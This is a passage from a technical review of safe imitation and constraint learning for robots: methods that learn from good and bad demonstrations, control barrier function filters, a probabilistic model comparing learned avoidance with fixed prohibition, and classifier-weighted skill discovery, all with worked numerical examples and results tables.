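If every distribution were possible, the best one would multiply the archive's frequency of each step by $e^{\Psi/(1-\alpha)}$. Take an action with density 0.1 in the archive, 0.2 in the good recordings and 0.05 in the bad ones. With $\alpha = 0.5$,

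$$\Psi = \log 2 - 0.5 \log 0.5 = 1.5 \log 2, \qquad e^{\Psi/0.5} = 2^3 = 8 .$$

With the good and bad densities exchanged, the weight is 1/8. Other cases look like this:

| Good density | Bad density | Weight, $\alpha=0$ | Weight, $\alpha=0.5$ | Weight, $\alpha=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 2 | 8 | 512 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/512 |

An action that is equally common in good and bad recordings keeps the weight it would have had without the bad recordings, so harmless steps that appear in both do not count against the agent. In practice, $\alpha$ cannot be close to 1 because small errors in the estimated densities would then change the weights enormously, as the last column shows.

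The program trains one classifier to distinguish good steps from archive steps and another to distinguish bad steps from archive steps, then calculates the weights from their outputs. It uses these weights to learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for each recorded action, which takes into account where the action leads. Finally, it clones the good recordings and the archive, weighting each action by $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a constant. The original formula for learning $Q$ contained another exponential that made training unstable, so the program replaces that exponential with a straight line that never lies above it. Keeping the exponential and capping its input instead lowered performance and made the method fail on some tasks.

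They tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets covering four walking or running robots, four tasks for a robot hand and a simulated kitchen. Each dataset had one good recording and 10 or 25 bad ones. The archive mostly contained the same kind of behaviour as the bad recordings, plus between 1 and 100 expert recordings. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert:

| Method | Labelled recordings used | Average score |
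|---|---|---|
| Cloning the good recording | good | 2.9 |
| Cloning the archive | none | 26.4 |
| ReCOIL, an earlier method | good | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE without bad recordings | good | 78.8 |
| SafeDICE | bad | 19.5 |
| Weighted cloning with two classifiers | good and bad | 9.2 |
| ContraDICE | good and bad | 94.1 |

ContraDICE had the highest average on 17 of the 18 datasets. The bad recordings helped most on a task where the hand had to move a ball. With one of the two archives, they raised the score on that task from 34.5 to 92.1. On some other tasks, the version without bad recordings was already near the expert's level. SafeDICE had no access to the good recording, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it uses bad ones.

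These results are about skill more than safety. The "bad" recordings came from random or half-trained policies and from imperfect demonstrations of the hand and kitchen tasks, and the score measures return. UNIQ's tests are closer to the problem of forbidden behaviour, because their bad recordings exceeded a cost limit and often had higher returns than the safe ones.

Hoang and colleagues also estimate from their experiments that 2 to 5 bad recordings are worth about one good one on these tasks. With one good recording, ContraDICE did best once it had about 10 bad ones. Without any bad recordings, it needed 3 to 5 good ones. With many good recordings and no bad ones, an earlier method called ILID could do better on the walking and running robots. ILID discards steps that have no connection to good behaviour, whereas ContraDICE clones from the whole archive and may give a poor step a high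 weight.

### Which steps to blame

Labelling a whole recording as bad does not show which steps were at fault. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge in the UNIQ paper that their method does not separate the good actions in a bad recording from the rest.

SafeMIL, the method of Burnwal and colleagues, infers a cost for each step from labels on whole recordings. A network $\hat c(s,a)$ gives every step a cost between 0 and 1. The program repeatedly draws a "bag" of 128 short excerpts from the bad recordings and another from the archive. The score $S$ of a bag is the average total cost of its excerpts, and training minimises

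$$-\log \frac{e^{S_{\text{bad}}}}{e^{S_{\text{bad}}} + e^{S_{\text{archive}}}},$$

which pushes the bad bag's score above the archive's.

Suppose that running a red light makes up 10% of the steps in the bad recordings and 2% of those in the archive, and that the rest are ordinary driving. Training then raises the cost of running a red light, which is more common in the bad recordings, and lowers the cost of ordinary driving, which is less common in them. No one has to mark when the violation happens. But if all the bad recordings were made at night, night driving would also be more common in them, and the network could learn to assign it a high cost.

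The bags are necessary because a single comparison is unreliable. The archive contains bad recordings too, and a short excerpt from a bad recording may be harmless. If 10% of the archive is good, a bag of 8 recordings contains at least one good recording 57% of the time, and a bag of 64 does so 99.9% of the time. Larger bags led to lower costs on a swimming robot, but bag size made little difference on a navigation task.

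SafeMIL then clones the archive, giving a recording with total learned cost $C$ the weight $e^{-C/\beta}$. With the authors' value of $\beta = 0.5$, a recording with a cost of 1 has a weight of 0.14, and one with a cost of 3 has a weight of 0.002. They tested it with 50 bad recordings and an archive of 200. The table gives the average true cost minus that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs:

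| Task | SafeMIL | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 10.2 | 60.4 |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.9 | 25.7 |
| Point robot, goals | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| Point robot, circling | 39.2 | 4.8 |
| Point robot, buttons | −10.3 | −15.4 |

SafeMIL kept most of the return on the speed-limited robots while greatly reducing their safety costs. But on the circling task, it did much worse than an older approach that learns a reward by ranking archive excerpts above bad ones.

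Low costs on the archive's steps do not tell an agent which actions lead to trouble later. *OSIL* adds a second network that predicts the total learned cost still to come after an action. If a driver accelerates and a collision with cost 1 becomes certain ten steps later, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the acceleration already has a predicted cost of 0.90. The policy's training loss has two parts:

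$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{archive}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\hat c}(s, \pi(s))\big].$$

The first part clones the archive, and the second penalises the predicted cost of the action the policy would choose. This penalty also applies to actions that differ from the recorded ones, whereas SafeMIL can only reweight recorded behaviour. The weight $\lambda$ rises when the policy's actions have a higher predicted cost than the archive's and falls when their predicted cost is lower.

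Because the reward is unknown, the agent clones the behaviour in the archive. The paper proves a limit on how far a policy's return can fall below that of the people or programs that made the archive, based on how much its action probabilities differ from theirs. If the archive earns high returns, staying close to it therefore helps keep the agent's return high. The proof relies on a limit on the largest difference in any state, but training limits only the average difference, so the policy may still behave very differently in rare states.

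In tests on the same six tasks, OSIL's average cost was nearly 2.8 times lower than the best competitor's. Replacing the learned costs with the true ones made almost no difference on the three speed-limited robots but improved results on the circling task. The cost network also has to give similar representations to steps from the same excerpt. Removing this requirement raised costs on most tasks.

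*CHALIDE* (2026) instead looks for the point at which a bad recording diverges from good behaviour, which may come well before the accident.

### Keeping failures out of the policy's lessons

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, argue that failures and successes should train different parts of the agent. A collision shows that a situation is dangerous, but the actions that led to it are not worth copying. They therefore use both kinds of recording to estimate values, and only successes to train the policy:

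$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{successes}}\Big[\, e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))} \log \pi(a \mid s) \Big].$$

Suppose two successful recordings pass the same pillar, one 5 centimetres away and the other 30. Both reach the goal, so successes alone give little reason to prefer either. If several other runs hit the pillar from similar positions, the estimated value of the close pass falls. With $\beta = 1$, an action whose value is 1 below the average for its state has a weight of 0.37, and one whose value is 1 above has 2.7, so the policy then mostly learns the wider pass.

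Unlike SafeMIL and OSIL, this approach needs a reward at every step, including a penalty for collisions. It also shares a weakness with cloning, because the policy never trains on states that occur only in failed runs, although the failures can change which successful actions it copies.

The authors collected 200,000 steps from a trained controller in one simulated room, nine tenths of them from successful runs. They tested the resulting policies in that room and two others:

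| Training | Success | Collisions | Collisions, hardest room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning successes | 82.2% | 13.1% | 30.7% |
| Values and policy from successes | 83.3% | 12.3% | 27.4% |
| Values and policy from both | 80.8% | 14.8% | 32.4% |
| Values from both, policy from successes | 85.3% | 10.9% | 25.3% |

Using failures everywhere was worse than not using them at all, which supports the paper's argument. The benefit over using successes alone is less certain, because the difference of 1.4 percentage points is smaller than the reported spread of either result. The new method also differed from plain mixing in its share of collision steps, which made up 10% of the data but only 1.5% of each batch used for the value estimates, or about 4 steps in 256. Some of the improvement over plain mixing may come from this smaller share.

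Wang and colleagues then tested the policies on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one without further training. Only the new method completed all the courses without a collision. The paper shows individual paths from these trials but gives no failure rates, so the trials don't establish how reliable the method is.

### Good and bad marks on the same recording

A person can also mark the good and bad parts of a recording while watching it. Poole and Lee (2026) add such marks to existing imitation methods in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*. They argue that a comparison of two recordings is too weak a signal, because the better of two bad recordings is still bad.

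Each mark changes the probabilities that the policy gives to the available actions. Suppose that the policy chooses the recorded action with probability 0.6, and that the method's strength setting is 2. After a bad mark, the method divides the probability of that action by 2 and rescales, so the target becomes 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or 0.43. After a good mark, it divides the probabilities of all the other actions by 2, and the target becomes 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. An extra term in the training loss moves the policy in the direction of the target:

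$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\log \tau(s,a)\big],$$

where $\tau$ is 2 for the actions to discourage and 1 for the rest.

A good mark is more specific than a bad one because it favours a single action. The simulated walker in the experiments had 729 possible actions, so a bad mark discourages one and leaves 728 open. But plain cloning already favours every recorded action, so a good mark only adds emphasis, while a bad mark reverses what cloning would otherwise teach. Bad marks are therefore important when most of the recordings are poor.

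The navigation experiments used up to 50 good recordings and 50 imperfect ones that never reached the goal. A person marked the imperfect recordings, and the program assigned each mark to the preceding 600 milliseconds. For three walking, hopping and swimming robots with speed limits, a program generated only bad marks, based on speed violations. Across several imitation methods, adding the marks reduced undesired behaviour by up to 98%. In the navigation task with only 10 good recordings, it did so without making the agents worse at the task.

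### One safe expert and one fast expert

Good recordings may be hard to find because the people who drive safely are slow and the people who drive fast take risks. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, learn from one set of each. The policy should resemble the fast expert, whose distribution is $d^P$, but do only things that the safe expert, with distribution $d^S$, also does at least occasionally:

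$$\min_d \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, d^P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(s,a) = 0 \;\text{ wherever }\; d^S(s,a) = 0 .$$

Suppose the safe expert takes a long detour in 95% of runs and a short safe path in 5%. The fast expert cuts through a hazard in 60% of runs and takes the short safe path in 40%. A policy that imitates the safe expert's frequencies will nearly always take the detour. DexDICE depends only on whether the safe expert did something, not how often, so its policy avoids the hazard and takes the short safe path every time.

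To check only whether something happened, the program has to estimate from a limited number of recordings what the safe expert would ever do. It does this by training a classifier and applying a threshold to its output. If the threshold is too strict, the short path may count as unsafe because it is rare. The program also forbids harmless actions that the safe expert never needed, as do constraints learned from permitted behaviour alone. The problem has no solution unless some complete way of doing the task lies within what both experts did.

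Seo and colleagues proved that a policy that meets the condition exactly will, with high probability, never enter an unsafe region, but a trained network meets it only approximately. In simulation and on a real mobile robot trained from human remote control, DexDICE balanced safety and performance better than the methods compared with it.

### Wrong labels and mixed recordings

In ContraDICE with $\alpha = 0.5$, labelling a bad recording as good does more harm than labelling a good one as bad, because the weight of an action is proportional to the square of its density in the good recordings and inversely proportional to its density in the bad ones. Suppose a good action has density 0.2 in the good recordings, 0.01 in the bad ones and 0.1 in the archive. If a fifth of the "bad" recordings are in fact good, its density in the bad set rises to 0.048 and its weight falls from 40 to 8.3, so the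 agent still favours it. Now suppose a bad action has the first two densities swapped. If a fifth of the "good" recordings are in fact bad, its density in the good set rises from 0.01 to 0.048 and its weight rises by a factor of 23, from 0.005 to 0.115. The main experiments use a single good recording, so one wrong label there would make the whole good set bad.

*OSIL* tests the effect of wrong labels by replacing 10%, 20% or 50% of the bad recordings in the circling task with recordings from the archive. Safety worsened as the share increased, but with 20% replaced OSIL still did better than the other methods. Reducing the number of bad recordings from 50 to 5 also made the policy less safe, because fewer kinds of bad behaviour were represented.

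When the bad set contained clumsy recordings as well as dangerous ones, none of the algorithms compared learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks tested. There are many ways to earn a low reward, such as standing still, circling or heading the wrong way, and a small set of recordings cannot cover them all. The clumsy recordings also took the place of dangerous ones, so the algorithms had too few examples of dangerous behaviour.

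## Making an agent obey a learned constraint

A learned constraint only marks some states or actions as forbidden. To obey it, an agent can assign low values to actions that lead to forbidden states, pass each proposed action through a filter, or learn a policy that proposes only safe actions. Training with a Lagrange multiplier limits violations on average, so individual violations can still occur. The alternatives differ in what they guarantee when the constraint is right and in how they fail when it is wrong.

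### Putting safety into the action values

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) introduced SafeQIL, a method that never learns an explicit constraint. SafeQIL assumes that the agent observes its reward, can practise in the environment and has demonstrations from a safe expert. A classifier learns to tell the expert's states from the agent's, and its output $\varphi(s)$ estimates the probability that the demonstrations cover state $s$.

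Anwar and colleagues' method multiplies its network's outputs along a whole trajectory. One doubtful step can therefore condemn the trajectory, and the agent gains nothing by returning to safety afterwards. SafeQIL judges each step separately. For a step from the agent's own practice, it trains the value $Q$ of the action by minimising

$$\varphi\,\big(Q - [r + \gamma Q']\big)^2 + (1-\varphi)\,\big(Q - [\log\varphi + \gamma Q']\big)^2 + (1-\varphi)\,\max\big(0,\; Q - Q_{\text{demo}}\big)^2 ,$$

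where $Q'$ is the value of the next step. In a familiar state, the first term dominates and the agent learns from the reward as usual. In an unfamiliar state, the second term replaces the reward with the penalty $\log\varphi$, and the third discourages any value above $Q_{\text{demo}}$, the value at the most similar demonstrated state. An action that leads back to familiar states still has a fairly high value, because the agent can collect rewards again from there.

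Suppose $\varphi = 0.2$, the reward is 5, the next step is worth 8 and there is no discounting. The first target is 13 and the second is −1.6 + 8 = 6.4. Their weighted average is 7.7. If the similar demonstrated state is worth 6, the third term lowers the result to 7.0. The cap is only another penalty, so the value can stay above 6. With a reward of 50, the value would be 12, twice that of the demonstrated state.

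Even an accurate classifier gives the agent only an incentive to stay safe, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. Papadopoulos and Vouros proved that undemonstrated states are never worth more than demonstrated ones, but the proof holds only when the classifier answers yes or no. If the classifier labels a dangerous state as familiar, the agent isn't penalised there, and if it labels a harmless state as unfamiliar, the agent avoids it.

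They tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks. For each task, a person used a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations with no violations. The table gives average return and cost per episode. For Anwar and colleagues' method, it shows whichever of two settings had the lower cost. The "variational" method estimates a probability distribution over constraints.

| Method | Point robot, goals | Point robot, circling | Car, buttons | Car, pushing |
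|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 27.5, 49 | 58.8, 392 | 19.5, 299 | 1.5, 245 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3, 34 | 27.1, 29 | −3.8, 70 | −0.6, 57 |
| Anwar and colleagues | −0.5, 43 | 8.2, 34 | −15.8, 146 | 1.2, 179 |
| Variational | 21.9, 63 | 26.3, 5 | −14.1, 35 | −9.1, 56 |
| Adversarial imitation | 7.2, 45 | 11.9, 34 | 0.1, 98 | 0.8, 88 |
| Human | 11.4, 0 | 24.3, 0 | 14.1, 0 | 7.5, 0 |

SafeQIL had lower average costs than Anwar and colleagues' method on all four tasks. The variational method failed at both car tasks, but it had lower average costs than SafeQIL on three of the four. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that SafeQIL offers the better trade-off, but its returns on the car tasks were also negative. The averages come from only three training runs, and on the button task the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost was larger than its average cost.

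On the goal task, removing the penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost from 34 to 45. Removing the cap lowered the average cost to 29 but made it vary about five times as much between runs. More demonstrations generally worsened the trade-off between safety and return for SafeQIL and most of the other methods tested. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so that the demonstrations paired similar states with conflicting actions.

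### Filtering actions with a barrier function

A filter leaves the policy alone and changes an action only when necessary. A control barrier function tells the filter when that is. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it, and some available action must always satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -k\,h ,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $k$ is a positive constant. The agent may approach the boundary of the safe set, but ever more slowly, and at the boundary itself $h$ may not fall at all.

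Take the earlier example of a car driving towards a wall at speed $v$ with a maximum braking rate of $b$. If the wall is $d$ metres away, a suitable barrier function is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad \dot h = -v\Big(1 + \frac{a}{b}\Big),$$

where $a$ is the acceleration. Putting this into the condition gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

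$$a \le b\Big(\frac{k\,h}{v} - 1\Big).$$

For $v = 20$, $b = 8$ and $k = 1$, the limits are:

| Distance to wall | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 | 8 |
| 45 m | 20 | 0 |
| 35 m | 10 | −4 |
| 30 m | 5 | −6 |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 |

If the policy proposes coasting when the car is 30 metres from the wall, the filter makes the car brake at 6 m/s² instead. The filter finds the nearest permitted action with a quadratic program, as does the correction step of Pham and colleagues. The distance to the wall would not work as a barrier function on its own, because its rate of change is $-v$ whatever the acceleration. At 20 m/s, no action would satisfy the condition within 20 metres of the wall.

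If the barrier function and the model of the vehicle are both correct, a vehicle that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition stays in that set, whatever actions the policy proposes and however much reward they would earn. The guarantee covers only safety. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, note that a filter can make a previously stable controller circle endlessly or stop in the wrong place, such as a robot stopping in front of a pillar.

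The guarantee disappears if the barrier function is wrong. If the truck from the earlier example ($b = 4$) coasts towards the wall at 20 m/s with the car's barrier function, the filter first intervenes 45 metres from the wall. Even with full braking from there, the truck would hit the wall at about 6 m/s. A car with the truck's barrier function starts to brake at 70 metres instead of 45.

The slope of $h$ matters as much as its value. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that an error in the slope passes directly into the action. In the example, $h$ falls by 2.5 for each extra metre per second of speed. If a network estimated 5 instead, the filter at 30 metres would brake at 3 instead of 6, even if the network's value of $h$ were exactly right.

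### Learning the barrier function

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* shows how to obtain a barrier function when nobody can specify the failure states. The method needs demonstrations, a model of the system and a reference controller that pursues the task without regard to safety. It trains two networks in a loop:

1. Simulate the reference controller and label each state safe or unsafe with the current constraint network.
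2. Train the barrier network to be positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones, and to meet the barrier condition on steps between safe states.
3. Simulate the reference controller again, this time with the barrier network as a filter.
4. Update the constraint network to tell these filtered runs from the expert's, and start again.

Qadri and colleagues proved that an ideal constraint learner forbids every state from which the agent cannot be sure of avoiding failure. From any other state, the agent has some action that keeps it safe, so the labels suit a barrier function.

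The authors compared the result with a barrier network trained on true labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the expert's data as unsafe. Each entry gives the share of runs that ended in a collision (for the pendulum, entering a forbidden state) and the share that reached the goal:

| System | True labels | Learned constraint | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0%, 86% | 0%, 81% | 0%, 10% |
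| Pendulum | 0.6%, 99% | 0.2%, 99.8% | 5%, 95% |
| Car | 0.3%, 99.6% | 1.8%, 98% | 69%, 6% |
| Quadrotor | 1.5%, 98% | 17%, 77% | 75%, 0% |

The learned labels were nearly as good as the true ones except on the quadrotor, the system with the most state variables. To save time, these runs trained the barrier network only in the last round and searched a grid of actions before that. Running the full loop reduced the quadrotor's collisions to 9%. Using the constraint network directly, by testing a fine grid of actions at every step, led to collisions in 24% of runs and took about seven times as long to compute. The results also depended strongly on the threshold above which a state counts as unsafe. The authors suggest tuning it on validation data, which requires some way of recognising failures. A neural barrier function also lacks the safety proof that makes barrier functions attractive.

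Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, need neither labels nor the expert's actions, only the states the expert passed through. They build the barrier condition into adversarial imitation. The classifier that compares the expert with the agent must take the form

$$D(s,s') = h(s') - h(s) + \alpha\,h(s),$$

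which is positive when a step from $s$ to $s'$ satisfies a step-by-step version of the barrier condition. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a step may reduce $h$ by at most a fifth. A fall from 2 to 1.7 scores +0.1, and a fall from 2 to 1.5 scores −0.1. Training raises the score on the expert's steps and lowers it on the agent's, and it pushes $h$ above zero on the expert's states and below zero on the agent's.

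This effectively assumes that everything the expert does is safe and everything the agent does is unsafe. The second assumption becomes less accurate as the agent learns to behave like the expert. The paper acknowledges that the method may suppress safe behaviour that the demonstrations rarely show. The learned function serves as a reward for a policy or a cost for a planner, so nothing blocks an unsafe action outright.

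In a simulated maze with a wall that had not been there in training, none of the three versions of the method collided. Two of the three ordinary imitation methods collided in 12% and 21% of runs. The third, AIRL, had no collisions either. The researchers then trained agents in simulation, with randomly placed obstacles, and ran them on a small real car in four new layouts:

| Method | Reached goal | Collided |
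|---|---|---|
| Policy, ordinary imitation | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Planner, ordinary imitation | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Policy with barrier | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Planner with barrier | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The barrier versions were clearly safer, but even with no collisions in 20 runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence). The policy with the barrier hardly ever completed the task.

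A learned barrier can also require more than the motors can deliver. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) treats the motor limits as hard constraints and lets the filter relax the learned barrier conditions when necessary. The filter can then always find an action, but that action may not meet the barrier conditions. In a simulated racing task, the filter eliminated all unsafe episodes without lowering the success rate.

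### Training the policy so that it needs no filter

A filter that intervenes often can move the agent far from its learned behaviour, and it has to run at every step. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, use the filter during training instead. Their method assumes a known safe set and an existing filter for it, so the constraint has to be learned first.

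The simplest way to train with a filter is to add a penalty for the distance between the policy's action and the nearest safe one. Suppose that the expert's action is 10, the highest safe action is 4 and the penalty has weight $\lambda$. Minimising $\tfrac12(u-10)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(u-4)^2$ gives

$$u = 4 + \frac{6}{1+\lambda} .$$

The policy would choose 7 at a weight of 1 and 4.6 at a weight of 9, and it would exceed the limit at any finite weight. Very large weights also require the training algorithm to take smaller steps.

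Cao and Borrelli follow each training step towards the expert's actions with several steps towards safety. Each safety step computes the policy's current actions, finds the nearest safe action to each and trains the network towards those safe actions. If an imitation step moves the action from 4 to 4.6 and each safety step halves the excess over 4, eight safety steps bring it back to 4.002.

In practice, changing the network's parameters to correct its action in one state also affects its actions in other states. Cao and Borrelli proved that the actions still approach the safe set if each safety step moves them consistently towards it and the number of safety steps keeps growing. The proof covers only the states in the training data.

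They tested this on a simulated racing car. The expert was fast but broke the limits in 26% of episodes. The program kept asking it for the right action in states that the learner had reached. Every policy then drove without a filter:

| Training | Violating episodes | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Cloning the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Added penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
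| Added penalty, best weight (0.1) | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating, safe actions computed once per block | 6.1% | 5.142 s |
| Alternating, safe actions recomputed every step | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The last method broke the limits in 7 of 720 episodes, all in two of the six training runs. A weight sets the size of its safety steps. Violations rose to about 13% with weights of 1 or less, but weights of 10 and 100 both worked well.

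The proof does not explain this result, because its conditions did not hold in the racing task. The filter corrected only 6% to 7.5% of the states used in the safety steps, and most of the resulting change in the network's output fell on states that needed no correction. The improvement seems to have come from the data, since the safety steps changed where the car drove during training and therefore which states the expert labelled. When Cao and Borrelli cloned the expert from scratch, violations were 3.6% on data collected by alternating runs and 31% on data from ordinary cloning runs.

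Nobody has shown how the method performs with a learned safe set. If the set wrongly included a dangerous action, training would leave that action uncorrected, and no filter would catch it later. Cao and Borrelli still recommend a filter as a fallback. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) also avoid a separate filter, but they do so by building the barrier's limits into the network so that its output always meets them. This too requires a valid barrier function.

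### Learned avoidance and fixed prohibition

An agent that learns to avoid an action may still take it occasionally. A fixed rule can exclude the action altogether, but experience cannot correct the rule. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares these approaches in a mathematical model of an AI agent with many copies. In each situation, a copy either completes its task, for example by sharing a confidential document, or follows a rule of conduct by withholding it. The environment then rewards one of these actions.

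Suppose that people never reward sharing the document. After $n$ encounters with this situation, the learning agent shares it with probability

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+n},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ express its initial inclination to share or withhold, as if it had already seen that many examples of each being rewarded. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the probability starts at 50% and falls to 1/141, or 0.7%, after 139 encounters. It never reaches zero. An evaluator who checked one copy's decision at each of those encounters would see 4.5 violations on average, and this total keeps growing without limit, though ever more slowly. With $\beta$ = 10,000, the expected number over 139 encounters is only 0.014. Under a prohibition it is zero.

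Later training can also undo what the agent learned, though it does not affect a prohibition. If the agent learned to withhold the document over 100 encounters and then trains in an environment that rewards only task completion, the probability of sharing returns to 50% after another 100 encounters. A monitored violation becomes more likely than not within 12 encounters.

If the prohibition is a mistake and people want the document shared in 5% of cases, an agent that starts with $\alpha=\beta=1$ will share it in about 5% of cases after 1,000 encounters. With $\beta$ = 10,000, the agent will still share it in less than 0.5% of cases, so a large $\beta$ prevents violations but also slows the correction of a mistake. The prohibited agent never shares the document, and in the model all its copies disappear the first time sharing is rewarded, which happens after 20 encounters on average.

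That extreme penalty follows from the model's assumptions. Every copy faces the same situation and the same rewarded action, and only copies that choose it reproduce. The number of copies is effectively infinite, so a tiny share always takes the rarer action and survives. The probabilities of the situations and rewards stay constant and do not depend on what the copies do. Brennan and colleagues show that if copies that wrongly refuse a task can sometimes survive, the best policy may be to refuse every time until the evidence passes a threshold. Such an agent behaves like one with a prohibition, but enough evidence can still change its behaviour.

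In the model, the agent also sees which action was rewarded, even if it took a different one. A robot that always avoids a harmless part of the floor never sees what would happen if it went there, so its learned avoidance may last as long as a prohibition would.

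## Instruction networks that steer skill discovery

In unsupervised skill discovery, a robot learns a repertoire of behaviours before it is given a task, and a controller can later combine them to do whatever task comes up. Because there is no task reward during this training, the robot has no signal for which behaviours are acceptable. An instruction network provides one. It is a classifier trained on examples of desirable and undesirable behaviour, and its output scales the reward for learning skills.

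### How an agent discovers skills

A single policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ takes the state and a skill code $z$, a short list of numbers. The program draws a random code at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, so each code comes to produce its own behaviour, or skill. The agent earns reward for making different codes lead to different states.

Early methods, such as DIAYN, required only that the states reveal which code the agent was following. A robot can satisfy this by holding a slightly different pose for each code without ever leaving the spot. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, therefore reward distance too. A neural network $\phi$ assigns each state a point in a small space, and a step from $s$ to $s'$ earns

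$$r_{\text{skill}} = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)\cdot z, \qquad \text{where } \lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s) \rVert \le 1 .$$

The dot product measures how far the step went in the direction of the code. If a step changes $\phi$ by (0.6, 0.3), the reward is 0.6 under the code (1, 0), 0.3 under (0, 1) and −0.6 under (−1, 0). Over an episode, these rewards add up to the total displacement in the code's direction, so the best policy for each code moves as far as possible in that direction.

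The limit of 1 prevents the network from raising the rewards by multiplying $\phi$ by 1,000. It also means that two states can be 50 units apart only if the agent needs at least 50 steps to get from one to the other. The network therefore uses its few dimensions for differences that take many steps to produce, such as those in the robot's position on the floor, rather than for the angle of a knee.

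METRA was the first skill discovery method to teach simulated four-legged and humanoid robots to travel in many directions using only camera images. But its reward depends on how far the robot travels, not how it moves, so it rewards rolling as much as running over the same distance and doesn't discourage entering hazardous areas. Park and colleagues mention a backflip as an example of the diverse skills their method found, though a backflip might damage a real robot.

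### Turning videos into a weight

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, introduced a method called DoDont that steers METRA with videos:

1. Collect videos of desirable and undesirable behaviour, usually four of each. They need no record of actions or rewards.
2. Pair each video frame with the next one. Label the pair 1 if it comes from a desirable video and 0 if it comes from an undesirable one.
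3. Train a network $\hat p(s,s')$ to predict the label of a pair. Its output lies between 0 and 1.
4. Freeze this network and train the skills, multiplying the reward for each step by the network's output:

$$r = \hat p(s,s')\,\big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)\cdot z .$$

In the original derivation, the classifier's output replaces the distance limit of 1, so a step that looks undesirable can cover hardly any distance in the space of $\phi$. But with this limit, the videos affect the agent only after $\phi$ has been trained to satisfy it. Rescaling $\phi$ moves the classifier's output from the limit to the reward, where it affects the agent from the start. The two forms are nearly equivalent as long as the output changes little from one step to the next.

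A constraint network limits the actions themselves, whereas this weight changes only what the agent earns for them. How the weight enters the reward therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that a move through a hazard has a skill reward of 2.0 and a move over safe ground has one of 0.8. (A step can earn more than 1 because a code can be longer than 1.)

| Move | Skill reward | Classifier output | Multiplied | Added |
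|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hazard | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.05 |
| Over safe ground | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.75 |

Multiplying the skill reward by the classifier's output ranks the safe move above the hazardous one, while adding them reverses the ranking. Giving the classifier's output a weight above 1.33 before adding it would put the safe move first, but the weight would have to exceed 13.3 if all skill rewards were ten times larger. Multiplication gives the same ranking at any scale. Addition also gives the agent a reward of 0.95 per step for standing still in a safe place, while multiplication gives it none.

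Kim and colleagues compared multiplication with addition on the simulated cheetah, with everything to the left of its starting point marked as hazardous. None of the additive versions they tried matched multiplication, though they concede that careful tuning might close the gap. In *COLLIE*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a related method. They measured safe coverage, the number of different safe floor tiles the robot visits minus the number of hazardous ones. For the simulated ant among four round holes, switching from multiplication to addition cut safe coverage from 1,149 to 354. When the ant only had to stay in the northern quarter of the floor, the drop was much smaller, from 1,333 to 1,161.

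### Running, flipping and kitchen work

Kim and colleagues compared DoDont with plain METRA and with a version of METRA that used a hand-designed reward as the weight. They also tested SMERL and DGPO, two methods for learning several ways to do one task, with the classifier's output as the task reward.

In the first tests, the desirable videos showed a cheetah or a four-legged robot running, and the undesirable ones showed random movements. DoDont earned more running reward than METRA and covered more ground with both robots. METRA moved the four-legged robot mainly by rolling, while DoDont's robot ran upright. It also ran in all directions, although the videos showed only a few, so it didn't just copy them. The hand-designed weight worked for the cheetah but not for the four-legged robot, which has more joints to control. Robots trained with SMERL and DGPO mostly stood still. Both methods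 use the older objective, which a set of poses can satisfy, so their failure doesn't show whether their way of combining rewards is worse.

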